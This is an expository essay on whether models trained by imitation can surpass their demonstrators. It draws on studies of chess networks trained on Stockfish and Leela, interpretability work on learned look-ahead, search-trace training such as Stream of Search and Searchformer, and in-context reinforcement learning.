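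Selection avoids the averaging limit because specialists contribute most of the data in their own fields. For two demonstrators a and b, the paper proves that transcendence at temperature 1 requires

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b))(g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0.

Here r_x(f_a) is demonstrator a's expected score on question x, and g(a|x) is the probability that a wrote the answer to x in the data. The demonstrators who are better at a question must tend to be the ones who answer it.

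Suppose a cryptographer answers 90% of cryptography questions correctly and 30% of legal ones, and a lawyer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the answers in their own field, a model that exactly matches the distribution of their answers scores 84% in both fields (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3). The model beats both people overall without any change in sampling temperature, but it doesn't reach the specialist's 90% in either field. Selecting between experts therefore need not take a model past the best demonstrator on any one task.

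Abreu and colleagues tested all three routes with an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as who governs a fictional city. They trained language models on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about this world. In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it took its top choice, because about 20 experts agree on each true answer while the other 80 spread their errors over many alternatives. When the model sampled its answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

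To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and made experts write more often about the areas they knew. With enough experts, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy fell when experts wrote more about areas they did not know.

Generalization was much harder. The questions required combining two facts known to different experts, such as who wrote a certain film and which award that screenwriter had received. A model with a billion parameters could recall nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. More varied wording in the training text raised the score to 37%. The score exceeded 60% when the model could name the screenwriter before giving the award. Writing down the intermediate answer splits the problem into two questions, each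 of which some expert could answer, so it becomes a case of selection.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason why a network would learn to combine facts. If the training data contain more two-step examples than single facts, storing the facts and a rule for joining them takes less room than memorizing every example. The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and only about 54,500 facts, yet the model missed two-thirds of the new combinations when it had to answer directly. Either the joining rule took up a lot of room in this network, or its training did not favour the most compact solution.

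### Removing errors and searching more deeply

A low-temperature chess model inherits most of its skill from the players it imitates. In the games that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the 1000 model chose Stockfish's top move 22.6% of the time at temperature 1 and 29.6% at 0.001. A random choice among 20 legal moves, which Monroe and colleagues use as a conservative average, would be Stockfish's top move 5% of the time. By this rough measure, imitation accounts for about 18 percentage points of the improvement over random play and the low temperature for 7. Those 7 points also depend on the players, because the temperature setting contains no information about chess.

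Search improves play differently, by comparing the consequences of moves, so it can choose one that hardly any player would consider. Suppose a model gives a natural move a probability of 70% and a winning sacrifice 2%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds against the sacrifice from 35:1 to 1,225:1. A deep enough search would still play it. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction, stating that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

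Weakening a search engine does not reproduce human weakness either. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far Stockfish could look ahead, its strongest versions still best predicted the moves of nearly all human players, including fairly weak ones. They also note that Leela needs only 12 million games to go from random moves to a rating of about 3000. Maia 1100 learned from the same number of human games and plays at about 1500. The two ratings come from different pools, but that can't explain so large a gap. Leela's training games contain the results of its own search, which later networks can learn from.

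Lowering the temperature cannot remove any more errors once the model always plays its top choice. More computing time does not help the model either, whereas a search can use that time to look further ahead. Lowering the temperature also adds little optimization pressure at each move. If the best move already had a 60% probability, always playing it adds 0.74 bits relative to the model's own play at temperature 1.

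But small additions accumulate over a game. A player with an independent 60% chance of finding the best move at each turn would find it 38 times in a row in only about four games in a billion. A model that does this in every game shows 28 bits of selection per game, although each of its moves is one that most players would have made.

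## Chess networks trained to predict search engines

Most Lichess players look only a little way ahead, so a network can predict them fairly well without doing much search itself. A chess engine such as Stockfish is harder to predict because it chooses a move by searching through many possible continuations, and the network must reach the same answer from the position alone, in a fixed number of layers.

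### Copying Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of Stockfish's strength a network acquires when trained to predict the engine's evaluations. They took 10 million Lichess games, extracted about 530 million positions and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. The dataset, ChessBench, holds 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one at a time. Each evaluation, called an action value, is Stockfish's estimate of the player's chance of winning after making that move.

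A transformer then learned to predict these estimates. It receives a position and one legal move, and assigns a probability to each of 128 equal ranges of winning chance between 0% and 100%. To choose a move, the software runs the network once for every legal move, converts each set of probabilities into an expected winning chance, and plays the move with the highest. It compares about 30 numbers per turn but never plays out a line of moves.

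Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament among their networks and several engines and gave each program 10,000 puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found every move of the solution.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
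| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the demonstrator) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest network finished 412 Elo points below its demonstrator, Stockfish, so it should score about 9% against Stockfish. It failed about 460 of the puzzles, compared with about 20 for Stockfish. Memorization cannot explain the network's successes, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in the training data. The training positions came from ordinary players' games, but the network learned which moves were good from Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

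The same network earned a Lichess rating of 2895 against human players, which is grandmaster level. This rating isn't directly comparable to the demonstrator's, which came from games mostly against other bots. Against that pool, the network rated 2299 and the demonstrator 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network rated lower against bots because bots play on in lost positions where people resign, and because they punish tactical mistakes more severely.

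Stockfish also helped the network in won positions. The network has no record of its own earlier moves, so it could switch between several winning plans without completing any. When it rated its five best moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the software played Stockfish's choice.

### Why evaluations teach more than moves

ChessBench includes evaluations of the rejected moves as well as the chosen one, but most records of behaviour contain only the choices. Ruoss and colleagues therefore also tried behavioural cloning, in which the network sees a position and predicts only the move that Stockfish rated best. In play, the network makes the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

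The comparison used 9-million-parameter networks trained on data from a million games. The network trained to predict the best move solved 65.7% of the puzzles, and the one trained to predict action values solved 83.3%. Much of the difference came from the amount of data, since each position supplies one best move but about 30 action values. When both networks had 40 million training examples, the action-value network was still rated 252 points higher.

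The likely reason is that a best-move label doesn't show how the other moves compared, such as whether the second-best move was almost as good or lost the queen. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a target giving a probability to every move would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. The 2299 rating is therefore a favourable result for inheritance, and a network trained only on the engine's chosen moves would probably do worse.

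Giving Stockfish ten times as long to search brought no visible gain in the small networks trained to imitate it. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish label the million games at 50, 100, 200 or 500 milliseconds per move, and the networks trained on these labels solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of the puzzles, respectively. A larger network might have benefited from the longer search, but at this size the network's capacity seems to have set the limit.

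Low-temperature sampling also helps little here, because every label comes from a single engine rather than from players who make different mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to outperform its engine by much.

They also had the 9-million-parameter network play Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start. Its rating against bots was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. Ratings in the two games are not strictly comparable, but a drop of about 500 points suggests that much of what the network had learned depended on familiar positions. The shortcuts that Liu and colleagues found in simpler tasks also failed on unfamiliar inputs.

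### Monte Carlo tree search and Leela's training

Researchers have examined the inside of a network from the chess program Leela to find out how it arrives at its moves, which can't be determined from its playing strength. Of the network's two main outputs, the policy output assigns a probability to each legal move, and the value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

In normal play, Leela combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe in detail. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each round starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

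Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here P(s,a) is the probability the policy output gives move a in position s, N(s,a) is the number of earlier rounds that followed that move, and Q(s,a) is the average result of those rounds. The sum counts the visits to all moves b from that position, and c controls how much the search explores. When a round reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search carries the value back along the path, reversing its sign at each turn because a good result for one player is bad for the other. After many rounds, Leela plays the move with the most visits.

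This procedure can overturn the network's initial ranking of moves. In the earlier example, the network gave the natural move a probability of 70% and the winning sacrifice 2%. Suppose the search has visited the natural move 98 times, with an average value of 0.10 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the sacrifice once, with a value of 0.50. If c is 1.5, the formula gives 0.21 for the natural move and 0.65 for the sacrifice, so the search explores the sacrifice next. If the sacrifice's value stays high, the search keeps returning to it.

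*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a network built by the Leela team. The paper reports that the team trained it by supervised learning on tree searches that an earlier model had carried out. The policy output learned to predict the share of visits that each move received, using a cross-entropy loss. The network was therefore a predictor, and its demonstrator was the earlier model together with its search. The targets covered every move, much as Ruoss and colleagues had proposed for cloning. The training went beyond imitating moves, because the value output also learned to predict who won.

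Ruoss and colleagues rated a Leela network of the same series at 2292 when it played from its policy output alone and at 2858 with 400 rounds of search. Search during play therefore added 566 points. This gain does not measure how far the network falls short of its demonstrator, because the demonstrator was an older network running its own search.

### Reading the next move from inside the network

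Leela's network has 15 layers and about 100 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each square at every layer. A researcher can therefore alter what the network stores about one square without changing the rest.

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that were hard to solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move. They kept a puzzle only if Leela's network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller network gave none of them more than 10%. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4.

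Their main technique, activation patching, tests whether a network uses the information stored in a particular place. It has four steps:

1. Make a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer works.
2. Run the network on the altered position and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original position, but at one square in one layer substitute the saved activations.
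4. Measure how far the probability of the winning move falls.

Jenner and colleagues selected changes that barely affected the smaller network, to target whatever only the larger one had detected. They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a move with probability p.

In the example, the important square is h4, where the rook will land on White's next turn. Across all the puzzles, patching the square of this follow-up move at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55, or from 50% to 37%. The comparison excludes the altered square and the square of the first move, both of which would matter whether or not the network looked ahead.

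Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information reaches the first move. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens. One head in the twelfth layer often connects the follow-up square to the square of the first move. Setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads link squares in the pattern of a knight's, bishop's or rook's moves. In the example, blocking the rook heads at h4 would hide what a rook on h4 attacks. In puzzles with longer solutions, this kind of blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

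Researchers can test whether a network's activations contain a future move in readable form by training a probe, which is a small classifier, on those activations. Given the square of the first move, Jenner and colleagues' probe identified the square of the follow-up move in 92% of test puzzles. The same kind of probe did so in 15% when trained on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

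Patching and probing together supply the two kinds of evidence that a claim of look-ahead requires, but they were applied to a narrow set of positions. The puzzles have forcing solutions, and Jenner and colleagues kept only those the network solves. In 83% of these, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest of the filtered puzzles. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares lines, which they would call search.

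### Longer lines and competing lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles and reported that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead. This count includes both players' turns, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth. The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. Probes for that seventh move had low accuracy, but higher than on a random network, and Cruz places the move near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

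The solver's third move affected the first strongly in some puzzles and hardly at all in others. The effect was strongest when the opponent had just captured the solver's piece and the solver then moved elsewhere, and weakest when the solver moved to the square the opponent had just reached, as in a simple recapture. The same patterns appeared at different points in a line, and the attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified often handled them. The network seems to have learned a mechanism it can reuse at several depths, at least for certain kinds of exchange.

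Cruz also tested how the network handles competing lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two good first moves roughly equal probabilities. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the network favour the other line's first move. The later consequences of both lines therefore influenced the choice, and this influence is closer to search than anything Jenner and colleagues had measured.

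On a simpler reading of this result, the network may evaluate a few lines side by side, as it could with the courier's 16 routes, and leave the comparison to its output layer. A policy's probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the probability of one move raises that of the others. The attention head also appeared to process each line separately. Tree search does more, using the result of one line to choose which to examine next. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or relies on sophisticated pattern matching.

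### When the network discards its own solution

The network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues read a move from each layer of the same network by switching off the contributions of all later layers. Play improved with depth, from a rating of 1082 after layer 10 to 2268 for the full network. But with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 "forgotten" ones, in which a middle layer preferred the correct move and the final output did not.

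Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the follow-up square still had a large effect, and probes identified the follow-up move in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of the solved ones. The solutions were mostly sacrifices, and nearly half ended in checkmate, but in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They used an old version of Stockfish to score features such as king safety and found that the late layers increasingly favoured moves that reduced the opponent's threats. When they shifted the activations near the end of the network to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

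This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. It can't show that the preference is the only cause, because puzzles reward aggressive play in general. With the shift, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had previously got right. The final layer still improves play overall, since the network's rating falls from 2268 to 1670 without it.

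A preference like this makes sense for a predictor with limited computation. Most sacrifices lose, so a general bias against them lowers the average prediction error even if it sometimes spoils a correct calculation. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the training target itself contained the bias by running Leela's search on the forgotten puzzles with the original training settings. The search gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average, while the network gave that move a median probability of 16%. The search used the network under study, so it only approximates the earlier engine that produced the training data. Even so, the target that the network would have learned from was correct, so the error lay in the network's prediction.

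### What a single pass can absorb

A single pass through the network can reproduce much of what a search finds. It can evaluate unfamiliar positions well enough to solve most puzzles, follow a forcing line for several turns and perhaps consider two lines at once. It falls furthest short of search on the forgotten puzzles, where the move that usually works is wrong and trying the alternatives reveals this.

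In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose, so running the network on those two positions and comparing the values would have been enough to pick the correct move. When Sandmann and colleagues let Leela search normally, it found the correct first move in 54% of the forgotten puzzles with a limit of 8 positions, 92% with 128 and 99% with 2,048.

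A search engine also gets some of its strength from choosing which lines to examine next. The Stockfish that labelled ChessBench had to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including the hopeless ones, or about 1.5 seconds per position. When it could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves, its rating rose from 2711 to 2935. A network with a fixed number of layers has little room to redirect its computation, and adding layers may not help much. When Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with equal numbers of parameters, the one with 16 layers solved 81.3% of puzzles and the one with 32 layers solved 79.5%.

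These networks therefore inherit much, but not all, of the optimization pressure. For Stockfish, the loss is 412 rating points. For Leela, the forgotten puzzles show a loss but not its overall size.

A series of networks can improve even though each one falls short of the search it learns to predict. Leela's developers use a network to guide a new search, which can find moves the network alone would miss. The next network learns to predict the results, gaining part of the search's added strength, and gives the following search better first guesses. The process still depends on these guesses, because they guide the search and training can only pass on moves that the search finds.

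## Models trained on records of searching and learning

The networks trained to predict Stockfish and Leela were given the results of searches but not the steps. Other researchers have recorded the steps, including false starts, and trained models to predict the whole record. These models learn to produce each step from the ones before it and can continue until they reach their output limit, whereas a model trained only on results learns to go directly from a problem to the demonstrator's final choice.

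### A search worked by hand

In the number game Countdown, a player combines the given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once and keeping every result whole. Suppose the numbers are 4, 6 and 9, and the target is 30. One written search runs as follows:

1. 4 + 6 = 10, leaving 9 and 10.
2. 9 + 10 = 19, not 30.
3. 10 − 9 = 1, not 30.
4. 9 × 10 = 90, not 30.
5. Go back to 4, 6 and 9.
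6. 9 − 4 = 5, leaving 5 and 6.
7. 5 + 6 = 11, not 30.
8. 6 − 5 = 1, not 30.
9. 5 × 6 = 30, the target.

A record of only the solution would contain lines 6 and 9. To predict line 6 directly from the problem, a network has to work out in advance that 5 and 6 will make 30. Predicting each line of the full record takes much less computation. Line 2 takes one addition and one comparison, and line 5 takes a check that 9 and 10 have no combinations left. A model that predicts every line correctly, adding each to the text before predicting the next, has carried out the search, although no single prediction involved much searching.

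How much the model searches depends on how much text it writes. If the software stops the model after line 5, the model has no answer. There are 48 possible sequences of operations with three numbers, 1,152 with four and 46,080 with five, so harder problems can need far longer records. Large language models that write out their reasoning before answering also do more computation by producing more text.

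### Stream of Search

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models on records of 12 simple search programs attempting Countdown problems with four numbers and targets from 10 to 100. Some programs used depth-first search, which follows one line to its end before backing up, and others used breadth-first search, which extends several lines one step at a time. The programs solved about 57% of the 500,000 problems, and the failed searches stayed in the training data.

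Each training sequence lists the available numbers, the operations tried, the moves between branches and the checks against the target. In one example, with the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target 18, the program generates 30 intermediate states before it finds that (74 − 44) − (36 − 24) = 18. The comparison model's record for the same problem has three operations.

Both models had 250 million parameters and trained for the same number of steps. The model trained on searches solved 51.3% of new problems and the model trained on solutions solved 25.7%, even though the search model's training data contained fewer correct solutions (285,000 versus 500,000). The search model solved 49.0% of problems whose targets were absent from its training data.

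The model scored slightly below the average of the 12 programs it imitated. The programs had the advantage of exact arithmetic, while the model made about two arithmetic errors per search. The model also did not follow any one program's method closely. The states it visited overlapped most with those of a depth-first program, but the overlap score was only 0.57 out of 1.

The search model also wrote far more text per problem than the solution-only model. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave the two kinds of model equal computing budgets by letting the solution-only model make many attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The solution-only model then did better on Countdown, and the search model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles. Filtering many attempts adds optimization pressure, so the test compares inherited search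 with added selection, and the Countdown result does not show that the solution-only model inherited more optimization.

Qin and colleagues also found that their search model copied the flaws of the depth-first program that generated its training data. On Countdown problems where the program made many mistakes, the search model tended to make many too, whereas the solution-only model usually succeeded within ten attempts. When they removed one intermediate step from the training searches, the search model performed about as well as the solution-only one. The network could apparently do that step internally, and writing it out had wasted space.

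### Searchformer

A\* is a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It keeps a list of places it could examine next and always picks the one with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the algorithm's steps in mazes and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make it unsolvable.

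A training sequence gives the maze, then a trace of A*'s steps, then the shortest path. In the trace, "create" marks a cell A* adds to its list, and "close" marks a cell it examines. Each entry also gives the cell's coordinates, its distance from the start and its estimated distance from the goal. In a 3 × 3 example, A* closes cell (0, 1) and creates (0, 0) and (1, 1), each two steps from the start and an estimated one step from the goal. It then closes (0, 0), reaches the goal from there and never closes (1, 1). The comparison model's sequences leave out the trace.

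In more than 90% of test mazes, the models trained on search traces reproduced A*'s output exactly, often for thousands of tokens. The models trained only on solutions had to write about a tenth as much but did worse, especially with 100,000 training examples or fewer and in larger mazes.

The gap was smaller in Sokoban. Lehnert and colleagues sampled 64 answers for each of 200 puzzles and checked whether any was an optimal plan. With 45 million parameters, the model trained on traces found an optimal plan for 90.8% of puzzles, and the model trained only on solutions found one for 86.8%. A solution-only model with about 750 million parameters reached 92.2%, so a larger network can partly make up for the missing trace. A* solves every puzzle in the set because the researchers included only puzzles it could solve. The imitators' traces were about as long as A*'s on average, so imitation alone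 made the search neither more successful nor more efficient than A*'s.

### Further training on successful traces

Both groups then trained their models on the models' own successful output. Lehnert and colleagues had their model attempt each training puzzle 32 times. They kept the shortest attempt if it ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the original A* trace, and otherwise kept the original. They retrained the model on the result and repeated the procedure twice. They called the resulting models Searchformer. Gandhi and colleagues used STaR, a similar method that retrains a model on its own correct solutions. They separately tried reinforcement learning with a reward for correct, short searches.

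| Measure | Demonstrator | Solutions only | Imitation of traces | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown problems solved | about 57% (average program, training problems) | 25.7% | 51.3% | 55.6% (STaR), 56.5% (reinforcement learning) |
| Sokoban puzzles solved optimally, 45 million parameters | 100% (A*) | 86.8% | 90.8% | 93.7% |

On the puzzles it solved optimally, Searchformer's traces were 26.8% shorter than those of its demonstrator, A*. The improvement came from selection. Keeping the shortest of 32 attempts can add about five bits of optimization pressure per puzzle in each round, by the measure applied to the courier's routes.

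The Countdown models solved about 36% of a set of problems on which the original searches had failed, and about 4% of a set that none of the 12 programs could solve. The 4% is stronger evidence of new ability, since another of the 12 programs might have solved many problems in the first set. But both sets came from the training problems, and selecting problems that the programs failed to solve favours any method that differs from theirs. Overall, the improved models did only about as well as the average program.

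Imitating a search may still make later training more effective. Qin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their search-trained model at every computing budget and led it to new strategies. The model trained only on solutions did better with one attempt after reinforcement learning, but worse with many. In some small games, repeated retraining provably leads to optimal play.

### Whether the written search produces the answer

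A model can write what looks like a search and still get its answer another way. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) examined the trace-trained maze models that Lehnert and colleagues released and found many cases in which a model wrote an invalid A* trace and then a correct path. *Position* (2025) describes maze models trained on traces that belonged to other mazes. Their paths were still highly accurate, and reinforcement learning improved the paths while the traces stayed almost entirely invalid.

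These results weaken the claim that the Searchformer models execute A*. They do not show that a model trained on correct traces does not use them, because training on mismatched traces teaches a network to find the path without them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on arithmetic word problems with checkable steps. Models trained on mismatched traces fell to 16–20% accuracy beyond the training distribution, no better than always answering zero. Answering without a valid trace, like the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues studied, can work on familiar problems but fail on others.

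Networks also differ in how faithfully they follow a recorded algorithm. In *Mind The Gap* (2025), networks learned breadth-first search without traces, and networks trained on traces predicted only the early steps well. This is less of a concern for the Countdown result, because Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the written search contained a correct solution.

### Copying a reinforcement learner

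Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, applied the idea to learning. They ran reinforcement learning algorithms on thousands of tasks, saved everything each learner did as it improved, and trained a transformer to predict the learners' actions. The loss was the usual cross-entropy, but the model's input spanned several episodes of a learner's history, so the model could use earlier attempts to predict later ones.

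One task, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal. The agent observes only its own coordinates, earns 1 point for each step it spends on the goal, and returns to the centre after 20 steps. A training sequence lists the agent's position, move and reward at each step. Early in a learning history the agent wanders and mostly earns nothing, and later it heads straight for the goal.

After training, Laskin and colleagues froze the model's parameters and tested it on tasks with new goals. As its context filled with its own moves and rewards, its play improved from one episode to the next. In the Dark Room tasks it matched the final score of RL², a method that trains directly for fast learning, and in a 3D water maze it came within 13% of RL²'s score.

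The comparison model had the same design and context length but trained only on expert behaviour. In most tasks it failed to improve. An expert already knows where the goal is, so its records never show a search for it. Laskin and colleagues also started both models with records of a partly trained learner. The expert-trained model roughly maintained that learner's level, while the other improved until it was nearly optimal.

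The model could also learn faster than the algorithm it imitated. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues recorded 2,000 episodes per task and kept every tenth, so the algorithm appeared to improve ten times as fast. The model trained on these shortened histories needed far fewer episodes to learn than the original algorithm, because training on about 2,000 related tasks had taught it what such tasks have in common, whereas the algorithm started each task with no prior knowledge. In the main experiments, however, the original algorithms ended with slightly higher scores.

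### How a copied process can pass its records

Suppose a learner scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive episodes, and the recording stops there. A model that sees only the last few episodes could fit all the data with the rule "do slightly better than the recent episodes". When the model runs, its own episodes enter the context. After it scores 5, the same rule leads to a score of 6, which is higher than any score in the data.

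The training data do not guarantee that a model will keep improving past a score of 5. A rule that improves up to 5 and then repeats itself fits the data as well as one that keeps improving, because no training example shows what follows a score of 5. If the recordings continue after the learner stops improving, an accurate predictor should level off too.

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, tested a case in which the records stop early. They took a program that walks straight to the goal and replaced its moves with random ones, all of them at first and then a steadily smaller share. They stopped reducing the randomness while the program still scored only 40% of the optimum in Dark Room and 50% in two other tasks. A transformer trained on these artificial histories went well past the best recorded policy on new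 goals:

| Task | Best recorded policy | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

Behavioural cloning could not handle the new goals. In Dark Room the trained model reached nearly 90% of the optimum, exceeding the best performance in its training data. But the demonstrator was a perfect navigator with random errors added, and the model may have improved mostly by leaving out the errors, as low-temperature sampling does in chess. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a model trained to imitate a learner would discover a strategy its demonstrators lacked. *Vintix* (2025) extends the noise method to tasks with continuous actions.

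### Learning to explore by predicting the best action

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer gains a similar ability through different training. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave a transformer a record of an agent's interactions with a task and trained it to predict the best action. The agent can be poor at the task or even act at random, because the best action used as the training label comes from a source that already has the answer.

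A model can be trained to predict which of several levers has the highest average payout. If lever A is best in 80% of the training tasks that fit the results so far, an exact predictor gives A a probability of 80%. Software that chooses levers by sampling from this prediction pulls other levers 20% of the time, and each result refines the next prediction. The model explores even though its training did not reward exploration. In tests with five levers, it matched standard algorithms designed for the problem.

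This procedure is known as posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling in the case of levers. Lee and colleagues proved that the model's behaviour follows exactly the same distribution under three main conditions: the model fits its training distribution perfectly, whoever produced the interaction records chose actions using only what they had observed, and the training is changed slightly for tasks with several steps. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) analyses a broader setting that covers both this method and Algorithm Distillation, in which one algorithm produces the history and another supplies the action to predict.

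The model can also outperform the algorithm that gathered its data. In one test, each lever's payout depended on a few hidden features, and the data came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored them. The model learned to use the features and lost much less reward. In theory, leaving out logarithmic factors, the total loss over K pulls grows at most like d√K for the model, where d is the number of features, and √(AK) for the data-gathering algorithm, where A is the number of levers. With 5 features and 400 levers, these bounds are 5√K and 20√K.

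However, the labels were the best actions, so the model did not outperform whoever supplied them. When Lee and colleagues instead took the labels from trained reinforcement learners, the model did about as well in Dark Room as before and still beat Algorithm Distillation.

### Context, tasks and the copied algorithm

Context length limits how much of a process a model can copy. The Countdown model had a context of 4,096 tokens, but searches with five numbers can take 60,000. Some Sokoban traces approached 100,000 tokens, and Lehnert and colleagues excluded those above 10,000. Algorithm Distillation needed two to four episodes in its context to learn a nearly optimal method, which rules out many games with episodes of thousands of steps. Longer output also brings diminishing returns. Qin and colleagues suggest that their search model lost track of the states it had already visited as its text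 grew.

The variety of training tasks matters because a model trained on only a few can memorize the answers. In a version of Dark Room with a hidden key and door, Algorithm Distillation showed no learning on new tasks after training on 1, 9 or 18 tasks, and some after 37 to 151. The best models had trained on 1,212 or more of the 6,561 possible tasks. With enough variety, the copied method can work on tasks quite unlike those in training. One model was trained on sets of levers in which the odd-numbered levers usually gave a reward. When the even-numbered levers usually gave the reward instead, it learned nearly as well as its demonstrator.

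A model trained on search records is also limited by the algorithm it copies. Qin and colleagues tried to improve their Countdown model by training it on a mixture of 32 search strategies. The model came close to what those strategies would have scored if executed perfectly, but it still struggled to beat the model trained only on solutions when that model was allowed repeated attempts. More training on the same searches could have added little, because most of the remaining errors came from the strategies themselves.

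## Small games in which an accurate predictor makes a weak player

The networks trained to predict Stockfish are weaker players than Stockfish partly because they predict it imperfectly, so better prediction should make them stronger. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses that even a perfect predictor would have when software turns it into an agent by acting on its predictions. In auto-suggestive delusion, the model treats its own action as evidence about something it cannot see. In predictor-policy incoherence, it chooses an action as if a weaker player were going to make the later moves.

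### The trader who knows something the model cannot see

A hypothetical trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and always makes a profit by buying before rises and selling before falls. The records include each trade and its profit, but not the trader's private signal. If rises and falls are equally common, a perfect predictor of these records gives buying and selling a probability of 50% each. After either action, it predicts a profit with certainty, because the trader never lost money.

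When software samples trades from this predictor, it buys and sells at random and profits only half the time, yet the model still predicts a profit after every trade. The expert's decision to buy was evidence of a coming rise because the signal caused it, but a decision sampled from the model is random and gives no evidence about the price.

Missing information accounts for the whole drop from 100% to 50%, since any trader without the signal would do as badly. The false certainty does further harm in tasks with several steps, where the model should be learning from its results. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, gave the earlier analysis on which Douglas and colleagues build, and one of their examples has five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best lever pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others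 10%. A model of the expert has to act without knowing which lever is best. After a pull a with outcome o, it updates its belief about the best lever θ by

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

Including the middle factor is correct when the expert made the pull. It multiplies the odds that the pulled lever, rather than any given other lever, is the best one by 6 (60% against 10%). A pull that pays nothing should divide those odds by 3 (25% against 75%). If the model made the pull itself but keeps the middle factor, it multiplies by 6 and divides by 3, so each losing pull doubles the odds.

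Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls each, and the model settled on a wrong lever in two of them. They then dropped the middle factor for the model's own pulls, which treats its actions as interventions rather than observations. All three new runs ended mostly on the best lever. The corrected procedure is Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues' pretrained model reproduced it under conditions that rule out a private signal like the trader's.

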